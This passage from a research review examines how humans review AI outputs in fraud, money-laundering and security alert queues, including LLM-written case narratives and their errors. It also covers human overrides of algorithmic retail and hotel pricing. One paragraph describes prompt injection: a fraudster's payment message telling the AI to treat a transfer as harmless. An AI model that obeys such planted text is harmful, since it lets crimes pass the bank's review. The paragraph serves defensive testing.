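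Haag found that AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI help. Most of that benefit probably came from the advice. Adding an explanation had an effect of 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the difference between types of explanation was not significant. Haag measured only accuracy, so these figures don't account for the extra time spent reading explanations.

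Screening warnings of cyberattacks is fairly similar to reviewing fraud alerts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four displays in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported mental workload (0 to 100) |
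|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

On these figures, a counterfactual is useful enough to justify three extra seconds, and letting people open the details when they want them works at least as well with less effort. These results are much more encouraging than those of the fraud experiments. But Rajhans didn't test people without AI help, and doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they nearly always were, a more persuasive display would raise accuracy by getting people to agree more often, but it could also make them less accurate on the few alerts where the AI was wrong.

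ContextBuddy instead shows investigators less information. It learns which kinds of information earlier investigators used and selects what is relevant to a new alert. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (*ContextBuddy*, 2025) trained it on simulated investigators and tested it on 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. When participants saw all the available fields, they classified 34 of 52 alerts correctly and took 187 seconds on average. When they saw only the fields ContextBuddy had selected, they classified 45 correctly and took 142 seconds.

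Participants reported using explanations about equally in both conditions, so the improvement probably came from having fewer fields to read. When they could switch between the short list and the full one, their accuracy fell back to 65%. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. The result fits what the merchant's analysts asked for, but professionals might lose more than beginners from a missing field, because they would have known how to use it.

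The newest test with financial reviewers, in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), measured their opinions. In it, 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared a list of features with an explanation that traced the path of the suspicious activity. They rated the path as clearer and more useful, and complained that with a list they had to work out the behaviour themselves. Their preference is plausible because an investigator needs to know where the money went, but the merchant's analysts also gave good ratings to explanations that didn't help them.

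Explanations can also change decisions in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as lenders, using an AI system's predictions of who would default. When an explanation showed that the system penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. If a lender makes viewing explanations optional, staff with profit targets may therefore not open them.

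### When do explanations cause over-reliance?

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a right first answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice from the AI. If the person's first answer already matched the wrong advice, nobody can tell whether the advice influenced them. The two fraud experiments didn't record a first answer, so they can't show how often analysts over-relied on the model.

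In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its data to produce enough wrong advice to study.

The explanations made the model seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switching to wrong answers. After accounting for these attitudes, however, people who found the model more transparent were less likely to switch to a wrong answer. The study found no comparable effect when the advice was right. It measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire and didn't vary them experimentally, so the evidence for how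 explanations cause over-reliance is weaker than the evidence that they change how people see the model.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice, or of doing the task themselves, against accepting the advice, which takes no effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. In two of the paper's experiments, with 340 and 286 people, over-reliance fell more when the explanations took less effort to use.

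Suppose a system proposes to freeze an account, and a reviewer without help would need ten minutes to read the transactions and decide. If the explanation links to three payments to a known fraudster, the reviewer can check them in 30 seconds. If it is a bar labelled "unusual transaction pattern, +155", the reviewer has to spend ten minutes reading the same transactions to check it. A busy reviewer will probably accept the bar as a reason to freeze the account, although it provides no way to discover a mistake.

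This may also help explain the results at the 2019 merchant. The analysts needed only about 40 seconds to look through a payment, so a list of six inputs could save them little effort. By the same reasoning, explanations should help more in long investigations, if they point to evidence the investigator can open. No experiment with fraud or money-laundering staff seems to have tested this.

Reviewers should also have more reason to check AI advice when a correct answer is worth more to them. In another of the 2022 experiments, with 114 people, over-reliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes tended to follow wrong advice more often, even though they took longer. The increase was only a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that reviewers will catch more errors just because the cases are serious.

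### Should reviewers decide before they see the advice?

A firm can hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept advice. Others delay the advice or require the user to consider why it might be wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But people trusted and liked them less, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

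People may be less likely to follow wrong advice if they have already made their own judgment. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of simulated medical emergencies, advice often arrived after participants had chosen an answer. When the advice was wrong, participants who had already answered correctly kept their answer 29 times and switched to a wrong one twice. Of the 12 answers that participants first gave after seeing wrong advice, six were wrong. However, those who answered early may have been more certain about the case to begin with.

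A first judgment can also make people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people sometimes gave a first answer that differed from the AI's. When they did, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for who was right. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. Singh and colleagues note that experienced analysts may be especially likely to ignore advice that arrives late.

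An alternative is to show the advice and ask reviewers questions about it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who answered AI-generated reflective questions became more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Answering the questions takes time too, and a reviewer who sees the same ones 400 times a day may stop thinking about them.

The merchant's analysts spent about 44 seconds on a payment without the score and 38 with it. If they made a first judgment without the score and then spent ten seconds comparing it with the score, each alert would take about 16 seconds longer than if they saw the score from the start. Over 1,000 alerts, that adds nearly four and a half hours, not counting any extra escalations.

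In a fraud queue, much of that time would probably be wasted. The reviewer already knows that the system flagged the payment, and every score lies within the narrow review band, so hiding the exact number withholds little information. The method is more useful where the system recommends a specific action, such as freezing an account. A firm could start with a random tenth of cases, hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has given an answer. At 16 seconds each, that would add less than half an hour per 1,000 cases, though longer investigations would add more. The firm could also measure how often reviewers abandon a correct answer after seeing the system's.

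## Do written case summaries help more than charts and scores?

Reviewers tend to prefer a written summary to a chart of feature attributions, but no published experiment seems to show that summaries lead to better fraud decisions. Banks have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft case narratives, which are short written accounts of why a system flagged a case. Some systems also gather evidence, recommend a decision or close the case themselves.

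### From a score to a paragraph

OCBC, a Singapore bank, has published an unusually full description of how its system for detecting money mules produces a narrative. A classifier first estimates the chance that a customer is a mule, using 280 features such as how many people have paid the customer in the past 180 days. TreeSHAP then calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score, and the system keeps the ten with the largest effects in either direction.

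Finally, a language model receives those ten features with their values, their contributions and the typical values for other customers. It returns a list of red flags, each with its reasons and the features that support it. Its instructions allow it to cite only the ten features and forbid speculation.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature called "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", with a contribution of +0.34. In a narrative, this becomes a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. The narrative is much easier to read, but it adds no evidence beyond what the classifier already had.

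The narrative is also one-sided. The language model receives both the features that raised the score and those that lowered it, but it is instructed to give suspicious patterns that explain the score. The output has no field for evidence against fraud.

### What improved at OCBC?

When OCBC replaced its fixed rules with the new system, monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share confirmed as mules rose from 61% to 89%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 a month to 269, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

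Yield probably depends mostly on the classifier, which chooses the alerts before the language model writes anything. But an alert counts as a real case when an analyst who has seen the narrative confirms it, so a persuasive narrative could also raise yield by convincing analysts that innocent customers are mules. OCBC also uses confirmed cases to retrain the classifier, so a wrongly confirmed customer could make it more likely to flag similar people. Nothing published suggests this has happened, but yield alone can't rule it out.

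OCBC also claims, based on feedback sessions, that narratives reduce analysts' mental effort. Analysts found the SHAP charts in an earlier version of the system slow to interpret. They said the narratives let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible and showed them warning signs they didn't usually monitor. Zhang and colleagues report no controlled comparison of analysts' speed or accuracy with and without narratives. At the 2019 merchant, explanations made analysts more confident without improving their decisions, so favourable feedback is weak evidence that narratives improve accuracy.

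OCBC could test this by showing narratives for a random half of its alerts and charts for the other half. A month might be long enough to compare review times. But in that time each half would include only about 17 customers who were not mules, so it would take much longer to compare how often analysts wrongly confirmed such customers as mules.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three had any evidence about reviewers or users, and that count generously includes an evaluation of 500 automated investigations. Gabani concludes that claims that these models help reviewers still need controlled studies of reviewers' decisions and workload. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* also notes that it is unclear how much each part of a combined system contributes.

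### How accurate are the narratives?

OCBC tested three language models on 20 alerts, all confirmed mule cases. Evaluators scored each narrative from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausible link to a known mule pattern | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
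| Usefulness for the analyst's write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate and fastest model. However, it scored only 2.90 for completeness, so it often left out signals that an analyst would expect. A reviewer can check a stated fact against the record, but may not notice a missing one.

All three models sometimes exaggerated feature contributions, occasionally by a factor of ten. The contributions are on a logarithmic scale, so a contribution of 0.34 multiplies the odds that a customer is a mule by 1.4, while 3.4 would multiply them by 30. The models also misinterpreted the ratio of money coming in to money going out. OCBC responded with stricter instructions and periodic human checks.

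Because every test case was a confirmed mule, the results don't show how the models write about innocent customers, for whom a persuasive summary would do the most harm.

One of the bank's published examples seems to contain a mistake that its analyst may not have noticed. The narrative describes an "entity" that has existed for more than 32 years and suggests that someone may be using long-established accounts for crime. The 32 years is probably the customer's age, the most influential feature in the classifier. The analyst confirmed the customer as a mule, and may well have been right. But if the narrative presents the customer's age as the age of the accounts, it also hides that the system used the customer's age, which the bank treats as a discrimination risk.

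### Do systems that gather evidence do better?

A written summary can be more useful if the system looks for evidence beyond the classifier's inputs. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that retrieves the customer's profile, relevant transactions, the bank's policies and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case. The model must cite a numbered piece of evidence for each important claim and list supporting evidence separately from contradictory or missing evidence. A checking program rejects drafts that cite nonexistent evidence or give the wrong amounts or dates.

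A citation can be genuine but "decorative", meaning that it had no influence on the recommendation. The system checks for this by removing an important piece of evidence and running the case again. Suppose the explanation gives one payment to a known fraudster as the main reason for escalation. If the recommendation and reasons stay the same without that payment, the original explanation was probably misleading.

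| | Language model alone | With evidence retrieval | With retrieval and removal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Citations to evidence that existed | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contained the stated details | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of numerical errors | 11% | 6% | 3% |
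| Appropriate response when key evidence was removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |

Retrieval produced most of the improvement, although the removal checks also helped. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the full system would escalate 75 of them, along with about 67 false alerts. The best conventional model, which analysed networks of transactions, would escalate 71, along with about 83 false alerts.

Torres and colleagues used artificial data. Their results suggest that a language model can write a better-supported account when it has to cite evidence, although even the full system failed the removal test about a quarter of the time. No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show whether reading such an account leads to better decisions.

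*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for cybersecurity alerts in which AI agents challenge one another. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another looks for evidence against that verdict and for checks the first agent missed. A third makes the final decision or sends the case back for more evidence. The system also distinguishes a search that found nothing from evidence that the activity was harmless. Money-laundering reviews need the same distinction, because finding no record of a customer's business doesn't prove the business is fake.

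An AI system that reads more documents also gives criminals more opportunities to mislead it. A fraudster could, for example, write a payment message that tells the AI to treat the transfer as harmless. Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable to hidden instructions, which succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. A bank should therefore test its system with hostile messages as well as ordinary cases.

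Co-Investigator AI drafts an entire suspicious activity report, which a human investigator then edits. Its agents identify possible crimes, analyse transactions, search outside sources such as news and sanctions lists, write the report and check it. Naik and colleagues had first tried giving case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. On complicated cases, these models invented transactions and conversations even when instructed not to, and checking the drafts cancelled out the time saved. Newer models are much stronger, but a firm should still subtract checking time when it calculates the time saved.

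Six investigators at one financial technology company rated Co-Investigator AI's drafts from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided the efficiency rating by five and reported a time saving of about 61%, but nobody had measured how long the work took. By the same calculation, the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. The efficiency rating is close to the middle of the scale, so the investigators seem to have found the drafts moderately helpful.

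### What happens when AI closes the case?

Revolut, a financial technology company, seems to be the closest public example of a firm where AI handles most alerts before a person sees them. According to PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*, AI handles the many simpler cases, and investigators see only the higher-risk ones. Revolut executive Cetin Duransoy says the AI performs "statistically significantly better" than human review. To assess that claim, an outsider would need to know how Revolut decided which was right when the AI and its reviewers disagreed.

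Sanctions screening is well suited to closing cases automatically because many alerts involve customers who only share a name with someone on a sanctions list. FinTech Global's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* (2026) describes a trial in which agents dismissed false matches on their own and agreed with investigators in more than 98% of cases. SymphonyAI, which sells the system, says the agents passed a case to a person when they couldn't find enough evidence.

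But when real matches are rare, 98% agreement is little evidence that the agent catches them. If only ten of every 1,000 alerts were real matches, an agent that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect investigator 99% of the time. The bank needs to know how many of the ten the agent caught.

FNBO, the Omaha bank that halved its research time, uses AI agents to gather information for investigators. Nasdaq Verafin, its supplier, says this avoids the inconsistent starting points that come from searching several systems by hand. In Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce*, FNBO's compliance officer says quality checks found that the agents identified 100% of cases needing further review. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases were checked. If the sample included only 30 cases that needed review, the agents could still be missing nearly 10% of such cases.

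Banks have a financial reason to let AI close more alerts. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* estimates that AI that only supports staff makes them 15% to 20% more productive, and argues that this often has little effect on a bank's profits. But an industry estimate quoted in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* suggests that false alerts take up about 27% of financial crime teams' hours, so even an AI system that closed every false alert would free only about a quarter of their time. Full automation is probably still uncommon, since Chartis Research found that 10% of firms used AI of any kind at scale for fraud, and 5% for money laundering.

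If a bank audits a random sample of the alerts its AI closed, the sample has to be large enough to find rare mistakes. Suppose the AI closes 10,000 alerts a month and 50 of them involved real crimes. A sample of 200 would have a 37% chance of containing none of the 50. A sample of about 600 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

### Could a fluent account hide what nobody looked for?

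The biggest danger is that an accurate narrative can still lead the reviewer to the wrong conclusion. In another of OCBC's examples, a customer had received payments from 97 people or businesses in 180 days. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a money mule, but someone collecting fees for a sports club could show a similar pattern. A narrative could describe the payments correctly even if nobody had checked for an innocent explanation like this, and a reviewer who read it first might look only for signs of money laundering.

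Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. They also warn that explanations can anchor a reviewer's judgment. This evidence comes from other uses of AI, so the effect on fraud reviewers is uncertain, but it is a good reason to test written summaries before relying on them.

Some of the proposed remedies would help more than others in the sports club case:

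- **Checking citations** would not help, because every payment is real. It catches invented evidence but not missing evidence.
- **Recording a first judgment** before reading the narrative could help, but the reviewer would have to read the transactions first, which would remove most of the time saved.
- **Letting reviewers choose when to see the narrative** would preserve the option of working without it. A busy reviewer may still open it immediately.
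- **Asking what evidence would change the reviewer's mind** might prompt a search for the club. It would probably work best if the bank kept it for serious decisions, such as closing an account.
- **Listing contrary evidence and missing checks** addresses the problem most directly, provided that the system doesn't fill the list with trivial points.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Changing a figure in a test narrative would show only whether reviewers check the stated facts. To test whether they notice omissions, a bank could take a real case with an innocent explanation and remove that explanation from the narrative but leave it in the underlying record. If reviewers often concluded that the customer was a criminal, they would be relying too much on the narrative. No published study seems to have tried this with fraud reviewers.

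### A screen with two layers

A bank can keep the reviewer's screen short and still store the details that an investigator or auditor may need later. Suppose a customer orders a £4,800 payment at 10:11, the system flags it, and the bank must decide by 10:41. A reviewer opens the alert at 10:22 and sees only the following facts, each linked to its source.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees | Basis for including it |
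|---|---|---|
| Amount at risk | £4,800, which is 96% of the customer's balance | Judgment |
| Time left | 19 minutes, after which the bank will refuse the payment | Judgment |
| First fact to check | The customer has never paid this account before | Limited evidence for short, checkable explanations |
| Second fact to check | The receiving account is 12 days old | Limited evidence for short, checkable explanations |
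| Strongest contrary evidence | The payment reference names a builder the customer paid £1,200 in May | Judgment |
| Missing check | Nobody has confirmed that the builder changed bank accounts | Judgment |

Because the narrative mentions the builder, the reviewer can ask how the customer received the builder's bank details. The mention doesn't settle the case, since a criminal could have posed as the builder and sent new details. If the new details came by email, the reviewer can ask the customer to call the builder on a number the customer already had. If the narrative had mentioned only a new recipient and a large payment, the reviewer might have refused an honest payment, or asked only whether the customer had authorised it.

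The second layer contains the full narrative, the score, the feature attributions, and every search the system ran, including those that found nothing. It also records what the reviewer opened and decided, so an auditor can reconstruct the decision. Software should copy amounts, dates and attributions directly from the bank's records, because a language model might change them. This is a design judgment, strongly supported by OCBC's tenfold errors.

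The evidence for putting details in a second layer is mixed. Details on request worked well in Rajhans's study of security alerts, but in the ContextBuddy test, a short list of fields stopped helping once participants could switch to the full list. A bank should therefore try the screen on a random share of its alerts first, and include some cases where the decisive fact appears only in the second layer.

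## When do people improve a price set by an algorithm?

People seem most likely to improve an algorithm's price when they know something missing from its data, or when a safety limit has stopped it from changing the price far enough. They often make prices worse when they follow an old rule of thumb or apply one discount everywhere. The evidence for pricing is better than the evidence for fraud review because some retailers have run experiments that let people change the prices of some products but not others.

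### Why is a bad price hard to recognise?

Unlike a fraud decision, a price can be slightly wrong. Suppose a shop buys jackets for £20 each, and its weekly sales are 300 minus five times the price in pounds.

| Price | Weekly sales | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| £30 | 150 | £1,500 |
| £36 | 120 | £1,920 |
| £38 | 110 | £1,980 |
| £40 | 100 | £2,000 |
| £44 | 80 | £1,920 |
| £50 | 50 | £1,500 |

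The best price is £40. A manager who charges £38 loses only 1% of the profit, but one who is off by £10 loses 25%. The weekly loss is five times the square of the error in pounds, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

A real shop doesn't have this table. It learns later how many jackets it sold at the price it chose, and the weather or a rival's sale may have affected that number more than the price did. There are also thousands of price changes, many of them small. To learn whether managers' changes help, a firm has to block some of them at random and compare the results.

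### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides?

Zalando blocked some of its category managers' price overrides in two experiments covering about 700,000 products. Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margin that the company's own forecasts predicted at the manager's price with the margin predicted at the system's price. The pilot experiment used only overrides from the bottom half of the ranking, because blocking those seemed less risky. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The full-range experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked every override in the treated group.

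Both experiments randomised similar products as groups, to limit the distortion from shoppers switching between similar dresses. The category managers in the pilot did not know about the experiment. The table shows how blocking affected the products it applied to.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: bottom half of the ranking | Up by about a third | −60% | +237% |
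| Full range: all overrides | Up by about 15% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Full range: bottom half | Up by about 15% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Full range: top half | Up by about 15% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking overrides raised prices because Zalando's overrides can only lower them. The 237% looks so large partly because the overridden products earned little to begin with, and in one half of the pilot sample they made a loss on average. The full-range experiment only weakly supports the pilot, since blocking similar low-ranked overrides raised profit by 11%, but the true effect could be zero. The clearest full-range result is that blocking the best-ranked overrides cut profit by about a third.

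The system's own forecasts favoured those better prices, but it didn't choose them. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the system has safety limits on price changes, which managers can exceed. When the forecast also supports the manager's price, the firm has two reasons to believe that the larger cut is safe.

The harmful overrides may result largely from the rule that a manager's discount applies in every country. A manager who discounts a boot because it is selling badly in one market also cuts its price in markets where it sells well. In both experiments, blocking overrides made prices vary more between countries. Interviews at Zalando also suggested that some managers override the system because they can't see how it reached its price.

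Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Blocking a discount leaves more stock in the warehouse, which the firm may have to sell for less later. If the profit figures leave out that lost revenue, they make blocking look more profitable than it was.

Filtering overrides by forecast can also block good ones. If a manager notices a trend before it appears in the sales data, the forecast will rate the manager's proposed price badly and the filter will block it. A firm could let through a small random share of low-ranked overrides and measure their results.

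### Why did Zara's managers cut prices so often?

At Zara, another fashion retailer, a manager for each country saw a system's recommended clearance prices and confirmed the final prices every week. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied 374,366 observations from seven clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in winter 2010, managers followed its recommendations only 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46% of the time in franchise countries. The median recommendation was no price change, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

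Before Zara introduced the system, its managers usually cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. The system maximised revenue instead, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. For example, selling 80 of 100 coats at £50 brings in £4,000, while selling all 100 at £35 brings in £3,500. A manager who watches the stock count will prefer the second result, even though Zara's managers earned more when revenue was higher.

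The managers' decisions fit this explanation. They were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week the stock would take to sell out. They also kept merging price groups, as they had before, to leave themselves fewer decisions.

A heavier workload affected the two kinds of manager differently. Each extra price to set within a product group made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for the franchise managers is weaker. Apparently, a heavy workload can push people back to an old habit or towards accepting whatever the algorithm recommends.

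### What changed their behaviour?

In summer 2011 Zara added a revenue measure to the managers' screen, showing the money earned in the sale so far as a share of what the stock would have fetched at full price. This had no clear effect on how often managers followed the system. In summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations more often, by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

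A manager who sees a figure of 43 may not know whether it is good, but can tell that revenue is behind if last year's figure was 47. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that just a reminder to use the system would probably have worked the first time, so the comparison itself seems to have mattered.

The franchise managers who had followed the system least changed most, following it 15 points more often, while those who had followed it most did so nearly five points less. Some of that convergence could have happened anyway, because unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average. The managers of Zara's own shops are also an imperfect comparison group, because they had helped to design the changes and Zara changed every manager's screen at once.

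Following the system more often is an improvement only if its prices are better. The 2008 pilot suggests that they were. The revenue measure was also generally higher in 2013 than in 2010, but many other things could have changed in those three years.

### Where does a person's knowledge pay?

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* tested overrides at a car-parts retailer. The merchants were deciding which products to drop, so this is only indirect evidence about prices. Their overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, raising it for products with growing sales but lowering it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that past sales are a much better guide to products that have sold steadily for years than to those just taking off.

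In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, the aluminium retailer gave each salesperson recommendations from a model trained on that person's own past prices. Seeing these recommendations led salespeople to quote more profitable prices, even though the model added no outside expertise. The paper attributes the gain to greater consistency, since people's pricing drifts over time for reasons unrelated to the order. A summary from Columbia Business School adds that orders from new customers benefit from human involvement, as complex orders do.

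How much people improve a price also depends on how good it was to begin with. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin studied a car-loan lender whose local sales force could adjust the prices set by head office. They estimated that the adjustments raised profits by about 11%, but calculated that a central, data-driven system could have earned up to 20% more than the sales force did. Phillips told Columbia Business School that local negotiators add a lot when the original prices are crude and much less when the firm has set them well. A firm that installs a better pricing system should therefore expect staff overrides to add less value, even if its staff are as skilled as before.

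Store managers don't always use their local knowledge well. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a Chinese pharmacy chain let managers at ten stores set the prices of 48 non-prescription drugs within fixed limits. Managers did little for two months, then raised prices by 5.7% on average, mainly on expensive drugs, and sales fell by 7.5%. Those averages imply that revenue fell by about 2%. According to Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024), stores with experienced managers had no significant losses.

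The researchers suggest that managers noticed the higher price on each sale more readily than they noticed the customers who went elsewhere. That is plausible, but lower revenue doesn't prove that the stores made less profit. If every drug had followed the averages, gross profit would have risen unless the original margin was above about 70% of the price. Whether the managers did badly depends on whether the chain wanted revenue or profit.

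There seems to be no comparable field experiment on insurance prices.

### Can a manager know more and still price worse?

A manager's knowledge does little to improve prices if the manager is too busy to use it. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) examines millions of recommended room prices at nine hotels, where the old price stayed in force until a manager changed it. In an earlier draft, Garcia and colleagues report that recommendations changed about once every seven days, but managers changed a price only about once every 35. Accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in.

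When managers did change a price, they chose exactly the recommended price 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Garcia and colleagues suggest that a large change catches the attention of managers who are too busy to work out their own price.

When managers set their own price, they moved it by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. They may have been right to move it less. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations overstated the necessary change by about 20%, so a necessary rise of 10% would appear as 12%. The pricing company has a reason to exaggerate, because a busy manager is more likely to act on a larger change.

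They then used a model to estimate what would happen if the algorithm set every price. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' decisions avoided only 1% to 3% of the profit lost through wrong prices. The algorithm would have avoided 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come simply from changing prices more often.

In this model, the 4% to 36% is also the algorithm's share of the information needed to find the best price. The managers could have supplied the rest, but they usually weren't willing to spend the time it took. No hotel has tested this full automation, and at the hotels near the bottom of the range, most of the loss would remain. It might be better to let the algorithm make routine changes and ask managers only about the few dates they are likely to know something about, such as the date of a local wedding.

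### Which prices deserve a review?

Suppose the jacket shop's system proposes a cut from £44 to £34. A manager knows that a rival has run out of similar jackets and believes the best price is now £40. If the manager is right, charging £40 instead of £34 earns an extra £180 a week.

The manager could also go too far. If the system's price is too low by *e* pounds and the manager raises it by *d* pounds, the weekly gain is

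5 × (e² − (e − d)²) = 5 × d × (2e − d)

An override in the right direction can still lose money if it goes too far. The gain is positive only if *d* is less than twice *e*. Here *e* is £6, so raising the price to £44 earns an extra £100, raising it to £46 earns nothing extra, and raising it to £50 loses £320.

Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that the rival's shortage matters, and otherwise £34 is the best price. The system's price is too low by £3.60 on average. Raising it by the full £6 gains an average of £36 a week, while raising it by £3.60 gains about £65, so a manager who is 60% sure should make about 60% of the full increase.

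The firm has to decide whether to request a review before it knows what the manager will find. The earlier value-of-review calculation becomes, for a price,

Net gain = n × f × b × d × (2m − d) − k − D

where

- *n* is the number of weeks the price will stand
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer knows something useful
- *b* is the number of extra sales from each £1 cut
- *m* is the average error in the system's price, given what the reviewer knows
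- *d* is the size of the reviewer's change
- *k* is the labour cost
- *D* is the cost of any delay

Suppose the price will stay in place for two weeks, a ten-minute review costs £6.70, and one review in ten reveals something like a rival's shortage.

| Case | Gain before costs | Net gain without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Manager moves to £37.60 | £13.00 | £6.30 |
| Manager moves to £40 | £7.20 | £0.50 |
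| Manager keeps the old £44 | −£28.00 | −£34.70 |
| Product sells a tenth as much, manager moves to £37.60 | £1.30 | −£5.40 |

The review is worth having only if the product sells well and the manager doesn't overreact. Losses from delay can also exceed the benefit of the review. If the jacket stays at £44 for one day while it waits for review, the shop loses about £66 on average, because in most cases the cut to £34 was right.

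By this calculation, review is most worthwhile for products with high sales and a large proposed price change, when a person has a specific reason to know more than the algorithm. This might happen when a product is new and has little sales history, a rival has closed, or a fashion has suddenly caught on. The results at Zalando suggest that recommendations that have hit a safety limit are also worth reviewing. Small changes to slow-selling products can go through without review, since even a perfect correction would not pay for the reviewer's time.

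### What should the price screen show?

To compare £40 with £34, the jacket manager would need a forecast for each price, which a list of the inputs that moved the price would not provide. In this example, a system with no data on the rival's shortage would predict 70 sales and £980 of profit at £34, and 40 sales and £800 of profit at £40. The manager can then consider whether the shortage would bring in enough extra customers to make £40 the more profitable price.

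| What the screen shows | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each option | "£34: profit £980. £40: profit £800." | Some support from laboratory tests of pricing |
| Comparison | "Sale revenue so far: 43. Same week last year: 47." | Followed by more use of recommendations at Zara |
| Reason for the change | "Sales have been 30% below forecast for two weeks." | Managers want it, but no study here tests it |
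| Safety limit reached | "The weekly cap prevented a larger cut." | Inferred from the Zalando results |
| Results of past overrides | "Your last 20 increases reduced profit by 4% on average." | Some support from laboratory tests of pricing |

In follow-up laboratory tests in the pharmacy study, participants who could immediately see information about competition and demand raised prices less than those who had to click for it. In another test, practice with feedback also reduced the tendency to raise prices. Gies College of Business suggests a simpler aid, a label on products whose customers are especially sensitive to price.

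Managers may also need to see why the recommendation conflicts with the measure they usually watch. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* suggests showing forecasts of different actions side by side. For the 100 coats, the screen could show that the smaller discount leaves 20 unsold but brings in £500 more.

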